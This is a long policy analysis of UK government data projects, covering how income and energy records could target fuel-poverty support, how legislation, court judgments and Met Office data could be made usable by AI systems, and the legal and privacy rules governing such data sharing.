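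Some of these payments are arguably not errors. The 146 households outside the target group that receive the discount are all on means-tested benefits, and many fall outside the group only because their homes are reasonably efficient. If the target is instead households that would need to spend over 10% of their income on energy after housing costs, DESNZ's hit rate for the same payments rises from 27% to 62%, while coverage barely changes, at 43%. The government therefore needs to choose a target before it can say whether the project has improved anything.

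### What better data could add

No one has published a test of the project's own method, but Brewer and colleagues have simulated several income rules using survey data. Their results give some idea of what HMRC's records might add.

A discount for everyone on means-tested benefits reaches only about a quarter of British households. Extending it to people on disability benefits that are not means-tested does little to improve the targeting, because it adds about another 9% of households in the poorer half of the population and another 10% of those in the richer half.

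An income test does better. Helping households with a total income below £30,000, adjusted for household size, would reach 78% of those in the poorest 40% of the population. Helping households where no one has an income above £24,000 would reach 75%. Each test would cover about 40% of all households, so about a quarter of those helped under the second would be outside the poorest 40%.

Testing a household's total income and testing only its highest earner's income look almost equally good on average, but they help different people. Of the 1.8 million working-age couples with children who would qualify on total income, 490,000 would lose out under the highest-earner test, and 71% of those are in the poorest fifth. About 780,000 pensioner households would gain, most of them in the richer part of the population. Brewer and colleagues call this trade-off uncomfortable but still prefer the simpler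 highest-earner test, because people who share a home would not have to add up their incomes. They suggest a higher income limit for families with children.

These figures show how well the rules would work if the government had accurate information. The survey asks people about their income and who lives with them, while an automatic scheme would have to infer both from official records. Brewer and colleagues warn that HMRC's address records contain errors that it probably cannot fix within months. A wage filed under an old address could make one household look poorer than it is and another look richer. Real coverage would almost certainly be below 75%.

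Some of HMRC's data would also be out of date. For a scheme starting in January 2027, HMRC would have complete information on self-employment, rent and investments only up to the tax year 2024-25. A self-employed builder who earned well that year but has had little work since would fail the test even though he needed help. Brewer and colleagues would use payroll data from the three months before the scheme starts, which is much more recent. This works for employees, but it could wrongly include a landlord with a small salary and a large income from rent.

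Energy data must be interpreted with even more care. A household can use a lot of energy because of a leaking roof, a large family or a hot tub, and little because of good insulation, an empty house or fear of the bill. The most useful sign that a household is rationing energy is probably that it uses less than its home should need. If a low-income household in a poorly insulated house uses half the expected gas, someone should at least get in touch. But to calculate the shortfall, officials would need data on the building as well as on earnings, benefits and energy use.

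A machine-learning model might pick up such patterns better than a fixed rule could. It would still have to be trained on households whose fuel poverty status was already known, such as those in the English Housing Survey, and it could not make up for missing information such as undeclared savings. Only about 12% of households are fuel poor, so a model that labelled no household as fuel poor would be right 88% of the time, though its coverage and hit rate would show that it was useless.

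### The case for targeting

The main argument for targeting help is cost. When energy prices soared in 2022, ministers had no good way to identify households in trouble, so they helped everyone, which Brewer and colleagues estimate cost £44 billion. They calculate that if the government did this again, the richer half of the population would get more than half the benefit.

The two largest schemes cost £35 billion between October 2022 and March 2023. One cut energy prices by 39%, and the other gave every household £400. The Institute for Fiscal Studies similarly found that the schemes did a lot to protect households but were poorly targeted and encouraged people to use too much energy, according to Caithness Business' *Urgent need to learn lessons from expensive energy support packages* (2025). The institute estimated that a better design could have saved £4.5 billion, about an eighth of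 the cost.

Brewer and colleagues propose a discount on each unit of gas and electricity for people on means-tested benefits and others who pass an income test. It would cost £2 billion and be worth £175 to the average eligible household. They would like enrolment to become automatic, but they do not think the data is ready. This winter, people outside the benefit system would have to declare that they qualify, and HMRC would check later. Some would never hear about the scheme, and others would get their income wrong or lie about it.

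This kind of discount is often called a social tariff, a lower price for people who have trouble paying the normal one. In March, the Resolution Foundation had proposed a larger version, described in *Calls for 'social tariff' amid fears energy bills could rise again* (Pickard Whitehead, 2026). It would have taken 21% off bills for households with incomes below £38,000, at a cost of £4 billion. A percentage discount gives more to people who use more energy. At 21%, it is worth £420 on a £2,000 bill but only £210 to someone who has cut her bill to £1,000 by living in one room. A fixed payment gives both the same amount, and they can still spend it on heating. DESNZ assumes that 47% of each Warm Home Discount goes on extra energy.

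Any income limit also creates a cliff edge, where a small rise in pay makes someone lose all their support. With a £24,000 limit on the highest earner, a family living on one wage of £25,000 would get nothing, while a couple earning £23,000 each, or £46,000 together, would qualify. Brewer and colleagues suggest reducing this loss with two levels of help, averaging £220 for households whose highest earner is below £18,000 and £85 for those between £18,000 and £24,000. Households would then lose £85 instead of £175 at £24,000, but they would also lose £135 at £18,000, and there would be a second limit to administer.

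### The case for helping everyone

The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that campaigns against poverty, argues that this winter's support should reach every household. In its *Helping households with energy costs this winter* (October 2026), Tims, Richardson and Wenham note that even a scheme for everyone on means-tested benefits, disability benefits or the State Pension would leave out 22% of low-income households.

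Households that a benefits-based scheme would miss are in nearly as much trouble as those it would help. In the poorest tenth of the population, the foundation expects "fuel stress" in January to affect 75% of the people the scheme would help and 65% of those it would miss. In the next-poorest tenth, it expects 49% of both groups to be affected. This is a serious objection to using benefits as the test of need, though it counts less against an income test, which would find many of the people a benefits test leaves out.

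Universal support also needs no claim form and doesn't rely on income data that may be out of date. It has no cliff edge, so nobody loses it by taking an extra shift. But making it large enough to matter is expensive. In the worked example, dividing the £30,000 now spent on the discount among all 1,000 households would give each just £30.

Some forms of universal support do more for poorer people than others. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Energy affordability* compares removing VAT from energy bills with spending the same money on a block of cheaper energy for every home. The VAT cut would save the poorest tenth £104 and the richest tenth £128. The cheaper block would save the poorest tenth £128 and the richest tenth £89, so it would favour the poor without income checks. A large family that uses far more than its block would get less protection.

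The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. The foundation wants a payment for everyone, with more for those most in need, and complains that the government lacks the tools to combine the two. It would also link the payment to past energy use, which risks giving the least to people who were already going without heating. A permanent scheme with a limited budget should probably be targeted, as long as people missing from the data can still get help. When prices jump suddenly, a payment to everyone is easier to defend, because officials have little time and people on middle incomes struggle too.

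### What ministers chose this winter

From 4 January 2027, councils in England will pay £100 each to as many as 20 million households in council tax bands A to D, according to HM Treasury's *20 million households to receive £100 payment* (2026). Councils can pay 13 million of these households automatically because they already hold their bank details.

The test is quick because it ignores income. A council tax band reflects what a property would have sold for in 1991. A well-paid couple in a band C flat will get £100, while a poor pensioner in a band E house will have to ask the council for help from a separate £100 million fund. The Treasury lists large families, pensioners in bigger homes and people in shared houses among those who might miss out.

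Twenty million payments of £100 come to £2 billion, the same amount Brewer and colleagues wanted to spend on payments averaging £175 to a smaller group across Great Britain. Financial News' *Treasury says poorest fifth of English households gain £230 from energy support* (2026) reports a Treasury estimate that support as a whole gives the poorest fifth of households in England about £230 a year, more than the average of around £160. But the government's choice of council tax bands suggests that it did not yet have an income-based system it was ready to use.

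### No published result from the project

By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have published any results from the energy project, including how many households it had matched or how often the combined data was wrong.

Official accounts differ on whether the work had begun. In January the government said that the five projects "have launched". DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), written for Parliament in July, describes the same announcement as "plans to launch" them. On 2 September Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the House of Lords that the project "seeks to bring together" the data and "will enable" the government to find households in fuel poverty. She was speaking in a debate, recorded in Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), on whether to give DSIT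 the legal power to share data for that purpose.

In its January response to the consultation on the discount, *Continuing the Warm Home Discount Scheme* (2026), the government said it was working to "unlock the data" for better targeting. It left open the possibility of larger payments for some households and wider eligibility before 2031. To decide on either, ministers would need to know how many fuel-poor households that don't get the discount now could be identified from the combined data, and how many current recipients would lose it under a new rule.

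## Making legal and weather data usable by AI

The legal and weather projects would change how reliably AI systems can use information that is already public. Acts of Parliament and many court judgments are online, and anyone can look up tomorrow's forecast. The projects do not need anyone's tax or benefit records.

### What makes data AI-ready

AI-ready data is data that a publisher has structured, described and licensed so that AI systems can find it, read it and use it correctly. This standard is stricter than requiring data to be open, machine-readable or accurate.

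Suppose a department publishes a spreadsheet of minimum wage rates. The data is open if anyone may reuse it, machine-readable if software can pick out the rows and columns (which is difficult with a scanned page), and accurate if every rate is right. Data that meets all three conditions may still not be AI-ready. If the file doesn't show which year each rate applies to, an AI system could give an employer last year's rate. AI-ready data doesn't have to be open. For example, a hospital could prepare well-labelled scans that only approved researchers may use.

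An older test by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit research body, shows that publishing data openly can achieve little on its own. By April 2024, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train AI, had collected 13,556 pages from the government's data catalogue. Yet across 195 test questions, AI models correctly referred to the catalogue's statistics only five times. Those models are now out of date, but many of the datasets may not have improved much. *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* (Horton, 2026) reports that the ODI brought more than 100,000 public datasets together in a prototype in March 2026, and that the results raised serious concerns about whether the datasets were ready for the National Data Library.

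Officials had published advice on the problem a week before the January announcement. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) adapts an ODI framework, which Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *An actionable framework for AI-ready data*, present in full. Public bodies should do four main things:

- Publish data in formats that software handles well, and offer both bulk downloads and an API, which lets one program request data from another. They should keep detailed records as well as summaries, because averages remove much of the variation that a model learns from.
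- Check the data's quality and publish metadata, meaning information about the dataset such as its owner, licence, update schedule and known faults.
- Give named people responsibility for each dataset, record changes to it and help its users.
- Establish the legal basis for using the data, assess the privacy risks and disclose known biases.

A checklist turns this advice into more specific questions. Does the team know whether it may use the data to train a model, or only to answer questions? Do records have stable identifiers? Could someone reconstruct the exact data used in training?

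The guidelines suggest a four-point scale for scoring the answers but set no pass mark, because readiness depends on the use. This is reasonable, since a collection of court judgments might work well in a search tool but be a poor basis for predicting who will win a dispute, as most disputes settle without a judgment. But a buyer learns very little from the label "AI-ready" unless the publisher also states what the data is ready for.

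### What The National Archives holds

The National Archives runs legislation.gov.uk, the official home of UK legislation, which includes laws dating back to 1267. The data.gov.uk entry *Legislation* describes the data as complete from 1988 for Acts and from 2014 for secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under Acts. Developers can download laws in XML, a text format with tags that mark where each section begins and ends. The Open Government Licence allows anyone to reuse the text, including in commercial products.

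Court judgments are on a separate site, Find Case Law, which was still in beta according to The National Archives' *About Find Case Law*. Staff at the archives convert judgments from Word into an XML format for legal documents. The collection covers England and Wales from 2001, with gaps listed in *Courts and coverage*. It regularly receives judgments from the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the Employment Appeal Tribunal, but not from the County Court, where many small firms' disputes end up, and it has none from Scottish or Northern Irish courts.

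The licence for judgments is also more restrictive. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v1.0* allows a company to copy judgments and include them in a product it sells, but requires a further licence for "computational analysis". According to The National Archives' *When you need permission*, this covers any bulk searching by a program to identify, extract or enrich what the judgments contain, and training AI on them is one example.

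This further licence is free, but the application has 29 questions. Applicants must explain how they will meet nine principles set by the Ministry of Justice, including protecting privacy, preventing bias and respecting the independence of the courts. According to The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence*, they must also disclose whether they intend to produce "fully automated legal advice". A decision can take a few weeks.

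One good reason for the extra caution is that judgments can contain details of people's divorces, illnesses and crimes, and bulk analysis would make it much easier to build profiles of them. Another is that courts sometimes revise or withdraw judgments, and users must then stop publishing the old version. A developer can delete a withdrawn judgment from a search tool overnight, but cannot easily remove it from a model already trained on it.

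A chatbot that fetches a single judgment on request probably falls within the ordinary licence, but a developer who indexes the whole collection so that AI can search it by meaning almost certainly needs the further licence. Legislation is therefore closer than case law to being ready for AI use, at least in its licensing.

### How an AI system would answer a café owner

A café owner in Leeds hired a cook on 1 May 2026. Her contract entitles her to a month's notice. On 7 December the owner asks an AI system how much notice he must give to dismiss her, and whether she could claim unfair dismissal.

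A language model can answer from what it learned in training, but the law may have changed since then. With retrieval-augmented generation, the system instead looks up relevant text before it answers. A developer splits the legislation into short passages, ideally one for each section. Another model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the passages with the most similar numbers. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is close to 1 when their meanings are similar. The language model then receives the question and the closest few passages, and writes an answer that cites them.

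An AI system could also query an official source directly. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a data owner publish a machine-readable description of what AI systems may request and how. With a suitable MCP service, the system could retrieve a particular section of an Act as it will stand on 7 January 2027, instead of relying on an old copy. The government's AI incubator already has an experimental MCP service for UK legislation.

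A good answer would be that the owner should give a month's notice. The legal minimum for someone who has worked between one month and two years is only a week, but the cook is entitled to more under her contract. Her job would then end on 7 January 2027. Employees whose jobs end on or after 1 January 2027 can claim unfair dismissal after six months' service, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Another law firm, CMS, gives the previous requirement as two years, which would have ruled out most claims by someone in her position. She will have worked for eight months, so she could bring a claim, though the owner might still defend it successfully.

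### Where the answer can fail

The system might retrieve a superseded provision. The old and new rules on unfair dismissal use almost the same words, so their embeddings will be very similar, and a search by meaning alone cannot show which applies in January. Legislation.gov.uk records changes and their dates, but its page for the *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) carries a warning that revised text may not be fully up to date. The site also publishes some provisions before they take effect, and labels a provision "prospective" if it has never come into force (*Employment Rights Act 2025, Part 2*, 2025). If a developer removes that label when splitting the text, the AI system may present future law as current.

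News reports can cause a similar mistake. Labour promised protection from unfair dismissal from the first day in a job, and the government accepted a six-month qualifying period only after the House of Lords intervened. An owner using a model trained mainly on coverage of the original promise might get the answer that every new recruit is protected.

The answer also depends on where the café is. The law firm Walker Morris notes that only some parts of the 2025 Act apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland has its own employment law, and employees there have generally needed one year's service to claim unfair dismissal. An owner in Belfast could therefore get a well-sourced answer that is wrong for him, unless the system prompts him for his location.

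Missing judgments are harder to notice. Find Case Law may contain a decision but not the appeal that overturned it. Most employment tribunal decisions are in a separate UK government database, *Employment tribunal decisions*, which lists 133,438 from England, Wales and Scotland. An AI system that searches only Find Case Law will miss most of them. These decisions can show how tribunals treat cases like the cook's, but they do not bind later tribunals, as an employment law editor told Personnel Today. A system that searches both databases could therefore mistake a single tribunal's view for settled law.

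AI systems also sometimes invent cases. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two sets of proceedings in which lawyers had relied on false citations. In one, a damages claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who submit false material risk referral to their regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation. Software could catch many invented cases by checking citations against Find Case Law, but the collection is incomplete, so a missing case may still be real.

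The hardest error to detect is a correct law wrongly applied. If the system finds the legal minimum and tells the café owner to give one week's notice, every citation will be genuine, but an owner who follows the advice will break the contract and could owe the cook about three weeks' pay. Similarly, an employer who knows about the six-month rule might set a probation period of exactly six months. CMS advises a maximum of 25 weeks, because the rules for calculating when a job ends can add a week of notice and take the employee past the limit.

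### How accurate AI is on legal questions

Retrieval reduces invented citations more than it reduces mistakes in applying the law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal sources and found that they gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Some of those answers cited real cases that did not support the point.

A later comparison was more favourable to AI. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that three legal research tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% on American legal research questions, while lawyers scored 69%. AI models have improved considerably since both tests. But neither test used UK law, and a lawyer advising the café could ask to see the contract, which a typical research question doesn't include.

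The Government Digital Service (GDS) and The National Archives finished the first phase of the kickstarter in April 2026 and concluded that the legal data was already close to AI-ready, according to GDS's *Data maturity* (2026). They held an event where 40 lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers tested how AI could use the data through MCP. Early evidence suggested that MCP made "a significant positive difference" to the quality of the answers. GDS gave no scores in its account, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was or which errors remained.

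The team decided not to build a legal chatbot. GDS argued that it would have had to compete with the world's largest AI companies on a fraction of their budget, and that government could do more good by developing ways to check AI answers. I think this is the right priority, because many of the wrong answers the café owner could get would cite genuine law.

The next phase, an alpha, will test possible approaches. It builds on earlier public funding. UKRI's *Project Odyssey* outlines a project to add machine-readable descriptions to the same legal collections and train language models on the result.

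### Where the £13.6 billion comes from

In its January update, the government said that legal problems cost smaller firms £13.6 billion a year. It gave no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from LawBite, which sells online legal services to small firms. LawBite commissioned a YouGov survey, which the consultancy Cebr analysed in late 2016, according to London Loves Business' *YouGov Survey shows UK SMEs encounter eight legal issues a year* (2017).

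The number was therefore about nine years old when ministers used it, and it came from a company with an interest in persuading firms to buy legal help. Start Up Loans' *Could better legal cover save your business money?* describes it as an "upper estimate", a qualification the government left out.

It is also unclear which firms the total covers. In Crunch's *Failing to take care of legal issues costing UK SMEs £13.6 billion*, a LawBite manager said that businesses with fewer than ten employees had three legal issues a year on average, at £2,240 each, and lost over £7 billion altogether. That is £6,720 a firm, so about a million firms would account for the £7 billion. But the UK had around five million small and medium-sized businesses, most of them tiny. Cebr may have counted only firms that employ someone, which would leave out most sole traders.

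Other estimates vary enormously. Surveys for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, measured small firms' total losses from legal problems:

| Survey | Estimated annual loss |
|---|---|
| 2013 | £100 billion |
| 2015 | £9.79 billion |
| 2017 | £40 billion |

The first figure appears in Legal Futures' *Massive unmet legal need among small businesses, landmark research finds*, the second in Blackburn, Kitching and Saridakis's *The legal needs of small businesses* (2015), and the third in the Legal Services Board's *The legal needs of small businesses*. Losses are unlikely to have fallen by 90% in two years and then quadrupled, especially as the share of firms with a legal problem fell only from 36% to 31% between 2013 and 2017. A few very large losses, or changes in method, probably explain much of the variation.

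Small firms lose a lot of money to legal problems, but better information would prevent only some of these losses. Late payment and non-payment are among their most common problems. A café owner whose customer refuses to pay for a wedding buffet may know that the customer owes the money but lack an affordable way to collect it. Problems with employees and contractors, the area closest to the government's example of employment contracts, made up £1.6 billion of LawBite's total.

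### Information, advice and liability

Legal information explains what the law is, such as a legal minimum of one week's notice. Legal advice applies the law to someone's situation, for example by telling an employer to give their cook a month's notice. The government hoped that AI would help firms understand how laws "apply to their individual circumstances", which is much closer to advice.

In England and Wales, a company can advise on an employment contract without being a law firm, because Parliament reserves only certain kinds of legal work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Solicitors, however, must carry insurance and remain responsible for their advice even if AI drafted it. Chatbot users may lack these protections.

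If the café owner acts on a wrong answer, the cook's claim is against him, wherever he got the advice. He might try to recover the money from the AI company, but he would have to show that it broke its contract or was negligent, and its terms will probably limit its liability. A court can reject an unreasonable exclusion clause, but a lawsuit over three weeks' pay would rarely be worth the cost. He is even less likely to recover anything from The National Archives, which excludes liability for errors in the court judgments it publishes as far as the law allows.

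Companies that build legal AI also want more certainty. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government invited them to apply for a scheme offering coordinated access to regulators. Around 10 to 12 participants will get up to nine months of help with how existing rules, such as those on client confidentiality, apply to them.

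### The Met Office project

Weather data raises fewer legal questions, but it is harder for a non-specialist to read. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates hourly temperature, wind, moisture and other quantities for each cell. Forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the outcome is. The results fill very large files in scientific formats such as NetCDF and GRIB, which ordinary office software cannot open.

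Climate projections describe the range of weather that is likely in a period such as the 2050s if greenhouse gas emissions follow a certain path. They cannot predict the weather on 3 July 2055, so they need clear labels to keep AI systems from treating them as forecasts.

The government did not say which Met Office datasets researchers would convert, or into which formats, but it said the project would include supercomputer time. Researchers would probably start by choosing the few quantities a user needs and extracting them for the right places. Each value would need a unit, a location, the time the forecast was made and the time it applies to. Developers would also want old forecasts alongside records of the actual weather, so that a model could learn where forecasts tend to go wrong.

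Simplifying the data too much would make it less useful. Suppose that gritting the roads costs a council £10,000 and prevents £100,000 of harm if the night is icy. The council should grit whenever the chance of ice is greater than 10%, which is the cost divided by the harm prevented. A forecast of "minimum 1°C" does not tell the council what that chance is. If the forecast gives a 15% chance of ice, the council should send the lorries, even though they will turn out to be unnecessary on 85 out of 100 such nights.

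The council also needs to know about the road itself. On a clear night the surface can freeze while the air a metre or two above it stays over 0°C, and bridges often freeze before the roads on either side. Whether ice forms also depends on moisture and on how much salt remains from the last treatment. An AI system would therefore have to combine Met Office data with the council's road sensors, route maps and gritting records, and give an answer early enough for drivers to finish gritting before the ice forms. Councils can already buy specialist road forecasts, so a fair test would measure whether they treat the right roads more often with the new system than with those forecasts.

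### The Creative Content Exchange

The Creative Content Exchange would address another obstacle to using data for AI, the need to agree on permission and a price. Wiggin's *Creative Content Exchange pilot scheme to begin* traces the exchange to the government's 2025 plan for the creative industries. Museums and archives would offer digitised photographs, documents and other material through the marketplace, and AI developers could pay to train models on it. The twelve institutions in the pilot, which include the Natural History Museum, the V&A and The National Archives, planned to test several commercial models.

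The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the exchange could help the government balance the interests of AI developers and copyright owners. Licensing a large collection in one place would be simpler for a developer than negotiating with each museum, and the museums would earn some income from material that is expensive to digitise.

The government aimed to launch a working pilot platform by summer 2026, a date repeated in the Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026). No launch appears to have been reported by early December, though the institutions could have begun a small trial without publicity.

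Meanwhile, many AI developers have been taking material without permission. The Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026) reports on a November white paper, which warned that bots were collecting material from cultural institutions' websites on an industrial scale and imposing substantial costs on them. A museum will struggle to sell a developer images that the developer's bots have already copied. It may do better by selling what bots cannot easily take, such as high-resolution files, detailed catalogue records and clear legal permission to use them.

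## Legal powers, privacy and public consent

The energy and health projects depend on records about named people, which departments cannot freely share with each other. For example, HMRC has information about people's earnings that the energy department lacks, and HMRC needs a legal reason to disclose it.

### Four layers of law

A transfer of personal records has to comply with four kinds of law at once:

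- A legal gateway is a law that permits one public body to disclose information to another for a stated purpose.
- Data protection law, mainly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), covers what each body does with the records. Each needs a lawful basis for using them, should take no more than it needs, and must keep them accurate and secure.
- Duties of confidentiality are strictest for tax and health records. HMRC staff who reveal a taxpayer's details without authority can go to prison, and a doctor owes patients a duty of confidence even when another public body would find their notes useful.
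- Human rights law protects private life, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A public body may interfere with it only if the law provides for this, the aim is legitimate and the interference is proportionate.

Complying with one legal requirement does not excuse a breach of another. A legal gateway might permit HMRC to tell DESNZ what every adult in Leeds earns. But if DESNZ only needed to know who earned less than £24,000, sending everyone's exact earnings could still breach data protection law.

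### What the Digital Economy Act permits

The obvious legal power for sharing data in the energy project is section 35 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017*. It allows a listed public body to disclose information to another listed body for an objective that ministers have set out in regulations and that applies to both. The objective must either improve a public service or help to provide a benefit. It must also aim to improve people's well-being and support the work of a listed body. Parliament must approve each new objective. Section 35 permits disclosure but does not require it, so HMRC could still refuse a request.

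One existing objective is to help people in fuel poverty by cutting their energy costs, helping them use energy more efficiently, or improving their health or finances. The Act treats people as fuel poor if they belong to a lower-income household whose home costs too much to keep warm. This definition is vaguer than the English, Welsh and Scottish ones because it sets no income threshold, efficiency band or percentage.

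Section 36 lets public bodies give information to gas and electricity suppliers, but only for schemes on a fixed list, such as the Warm Home Discount. Section 37 lets suppliers give information to public bodies.

A body that receives personal information under these powers may normally use it only for the purpose for which it was shared. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly passes it on unlawfully can face up to two years in prison. But the exceptions are wide, and allow a department to reuse the information to prevent or detect crime, for example, or to protect a child. If officials matching records for a heating discount notice that a woman who claims benefits as a single person appears to live with a working partner, the Act does not stop them from using DWP's data in a fraud investigation. Tax data has more protection, because these exceptions do not cover it and any new use needs HMRC's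 consent.

### What changed in February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amended the UK GDPR. Its new rules on reusing data and on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, ten days after the government announced the projects.

Under the principle of "purpose limitation", an organisation should not use personal data in a way that is incompatible with its reason for collecting it. HMRC collects wage records to work out tax, a purpose that has little to do with cold homes. Under the new Article 8A, a reuse counts as compatible if legislation authorises it and it is necessary to safeguard a public interest such as social security. HMRC could probably rely on the Digital Economy Act as that legislation, without having to argue that tax and heating are related. It would still need a lawful basis for the disclosure. According to the official notes to the *Data (Use and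 Access) Act 2025*, a body receiving data for the first time is not reusing it, so only HMRC, not DESNZ, would have to pass the compatibility test.

The Open Rights Group (2026), which campaigns for digital privacy, argues that the Act lets organisations reuse data without regard to why they collected it. This criticism is strongest for purposes such as detecting crime and collecting tax, which a new annex treats as compatible with the original purpose even if no other law authorises the reuse. It is weaker for the energy project because, according to the notes on the annex in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a public authority performing its own tasks cannot use the annex's provision for answering another body's request for data. The authority would have to pass the purpose test in some other way.

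The old law generally banned automated decisions, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new law as more permissive and built around safeguards. It covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that affect someone's legal position or affect them to a similar degree. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, contest the result and have a person step in. If the decision relies on health data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, along with a legal or contractual basis for the decision.

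### Applying the law to one household

The couple in the old terraced house, for example, have one wage of £22,000 and claim no benefits. Officials want to find them and help with their bills.

HMRC cannot identify this family without checking the wages of many people who are not poor. That is probably lawful, because the disclosure would serve the fuel poverty objective even though most of the records would not identify a family in fuel poverty. The amount of detail is easier to challenge, because HMRC could send a marker showing that nobody at the address earns more than the limit, instead of the salaries. The UK government's *Information sharing for public service delivery*, a consultation that opened in July 2025, describes a similar arrangement for free school meals, in which HMRC would send data to DWP, and DWP would tell councils which families were likely to qualify.

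Every body in the exchange must be on the list for the fuel poverty objective, but DESNZ was not listed until September 2026. It took over energy policy from an older department in 2023, but the order that transferred the powers left it off the list, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) admitted in its memorandum to Parliament. New regulations adding both DESNZ and DSIT came into force on 18 September, according to Parliament's online Procedure Browser.

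When the government said in January that the energy project had launched, the energy department could not use section 35 of the Digital Economy Act to obtain named people's wages. It may have had another legal route, since the Act leaves other powers intact. Officials could also have designed the project, or tested it on anonymous data, without any legal power to share personal data.

The regulations may themselves need correcting, because they added DSIT to the list after its break-up, when GDS already belonged to the culture department. Governments normally handle such changes through an order transferring powers between ministers, but a gap in one such order left DESNZ off the list.

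If DESNZ needs more recent energy data than it holds, section 37 lets suppliers provide it. Before any records are shared, the bodies involved must assess the privacy risks and agree on a business case, a sharing agreement and a security plan. The sharing agreement then goes on an official register.

Officials who get the family's personal data from someone else must also tell the family, normally within a month, but they can publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. With millions of households, they would probably choose the notice, and the couple would be unlikely to see it.

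If the match succeeds, DWP could write to suggest that the couple claim Universal Credit, because improving the finances of fuel-poor people is part of the objective. A discount through their supplier is harder to arrange, because section 36 covers only the schemes on its list. Ofgem, the energy regulator, plans a scheme to clear £500 million to £1 billion of customers' debts from the energy crisis, and the September regulations had to extend the list to cover it. A new social tariff might need another amendment before officials could tell the supplier that the family needed help.

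If software alone decides who gets the money, the rules on automated decisions probably apply, and the couple could challenge a refusal. If the software counted a disability benefit as a sign of need, the stricter rules for health data would apply too. These rights are of little use to a family the software misses, because they may not know there is a decision to challenge.

### Consent, authority and acceptance

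Consent means a particular person has agreed to a use of their data. Lawful authority means the law permits the use, whether or not that person agreed. Public acceptance means people in general tolerate it. A project can have any one of these without the others.

The energy project would rely on lawful authority. The UK government's consultation suggested that section 35 can provide a basis for using personal data for a public task, which does not require consent.

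Consent would be a poor basis for the project. It must be freely given, and a family that has to tick a box to get £150 off its bill cannot easily refuse. Asking every household would also bring back the forms the project is meant to remove, and people who never answer official letters would miss out again.

The government has done less to establish public acceptance. Its consultation drew 42 responses, but the fuel poverty questions covered only sharing data with suppliers for debt relief. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported consulting HMRC, the Information Commissioner and the devolved governments on the change that added DSIT and DESNZ to the list. Parliament's approval gives the regulations democratic authority, but few of the people whose records they cover will have heard of them.

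### What people told Ipsos

DSIT commissioned Ipsos to research the wider programme. For its *National Data Library Report* (2026), Ipsos held ten online focus groups and ten in-depth interviews between 11 February and 5 March 2025. The government published the results on 15 April 2026, after it had announced the projects.

Participants could see that sharing data might improve public services, but struggled to think of other benefits. Worries about privacy and misuse often outweighed the benefits they saw. Many assumed that the government already shared far more data than it does. The name "National Data Library" added to their worries because it suggested a central store that the public could browse. Some concerns eased when researchers explained that the library would help people access data held elsewhere, but participants often returned to the idea of one big database.

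Their support came with conditions. They wanted to know who could see which data and why, especially if anyone outside the public sector was involved. They wanted the purpose to be in the public interest, and they wanted to hear how they would benefit personally. They also asked for a say in how the library was run, including chances to opt in or out. Hearing that it would follow data protection law reassured them.

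The energy project would not easily meet two of these conditions. Participants preferred the library to give access mainly to anonymous or combined data, but crediting a household's electricity account requires identifying the household. The memorandum on the September regulations also does not mention an opt-out.

Research of this kind is good at revealing why people object and what might change their minds. But ten groups and ten interviews are too few to show how many people hold each view, and talkative participants can influence a whole group. The fieldwork took place almost a year before the announcement, so nobody was reacting to the five projects. Someone who disliked the idea of a national library might be happy to let HMRC confirm a low income in return for a lower bill. Researchers could test that with a representative survey, describing the actual exchange of data and asking whether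 people would accept it with and without an opt-out.

### The case for not asking everyone

The argument for sharing data without individual consent is roughly that people miss out on support because claiming it is a burden, and the state already holds the data that would identify them. On this view, it is fair to reuse that data in their interest, and officials can correct any mistakes.

The burden of claiming is only one obstacle. Councils told the government that parents fail to claim school benefits because they have not heard of them, assume they would not qualify, feel ashamed, or have too much else to deal with after a change in their lives. One estimate in the consultation is that 27,272 of the 37,041 eligible secondary pupils in Wales claimed free school meals in 2022, so more than a quarter missed out. Automatic payment would avoid all of these obstacles, which strengthens the argument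 for it.

Many fuel-poor households miss the Warm Home Discount because the rules exclude them. NEA, a fuel poverty charity, estimates that around a third of fuel-poor households receive no means-tested benefits and so cannot get the discount, however easy it is to claim. NEA wants the government to use HMRC's income data to reach them, but the data would help only if ministers also changed the eligibility rules.

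Combining records creates information that no official had before, even though the state already holds most of the data. A linked record can suggest who lives together, or that a family has stopped heating its home. Someone who accepts that HMRC knows her salary has not agreed to let another department work out whether she can afford heating.

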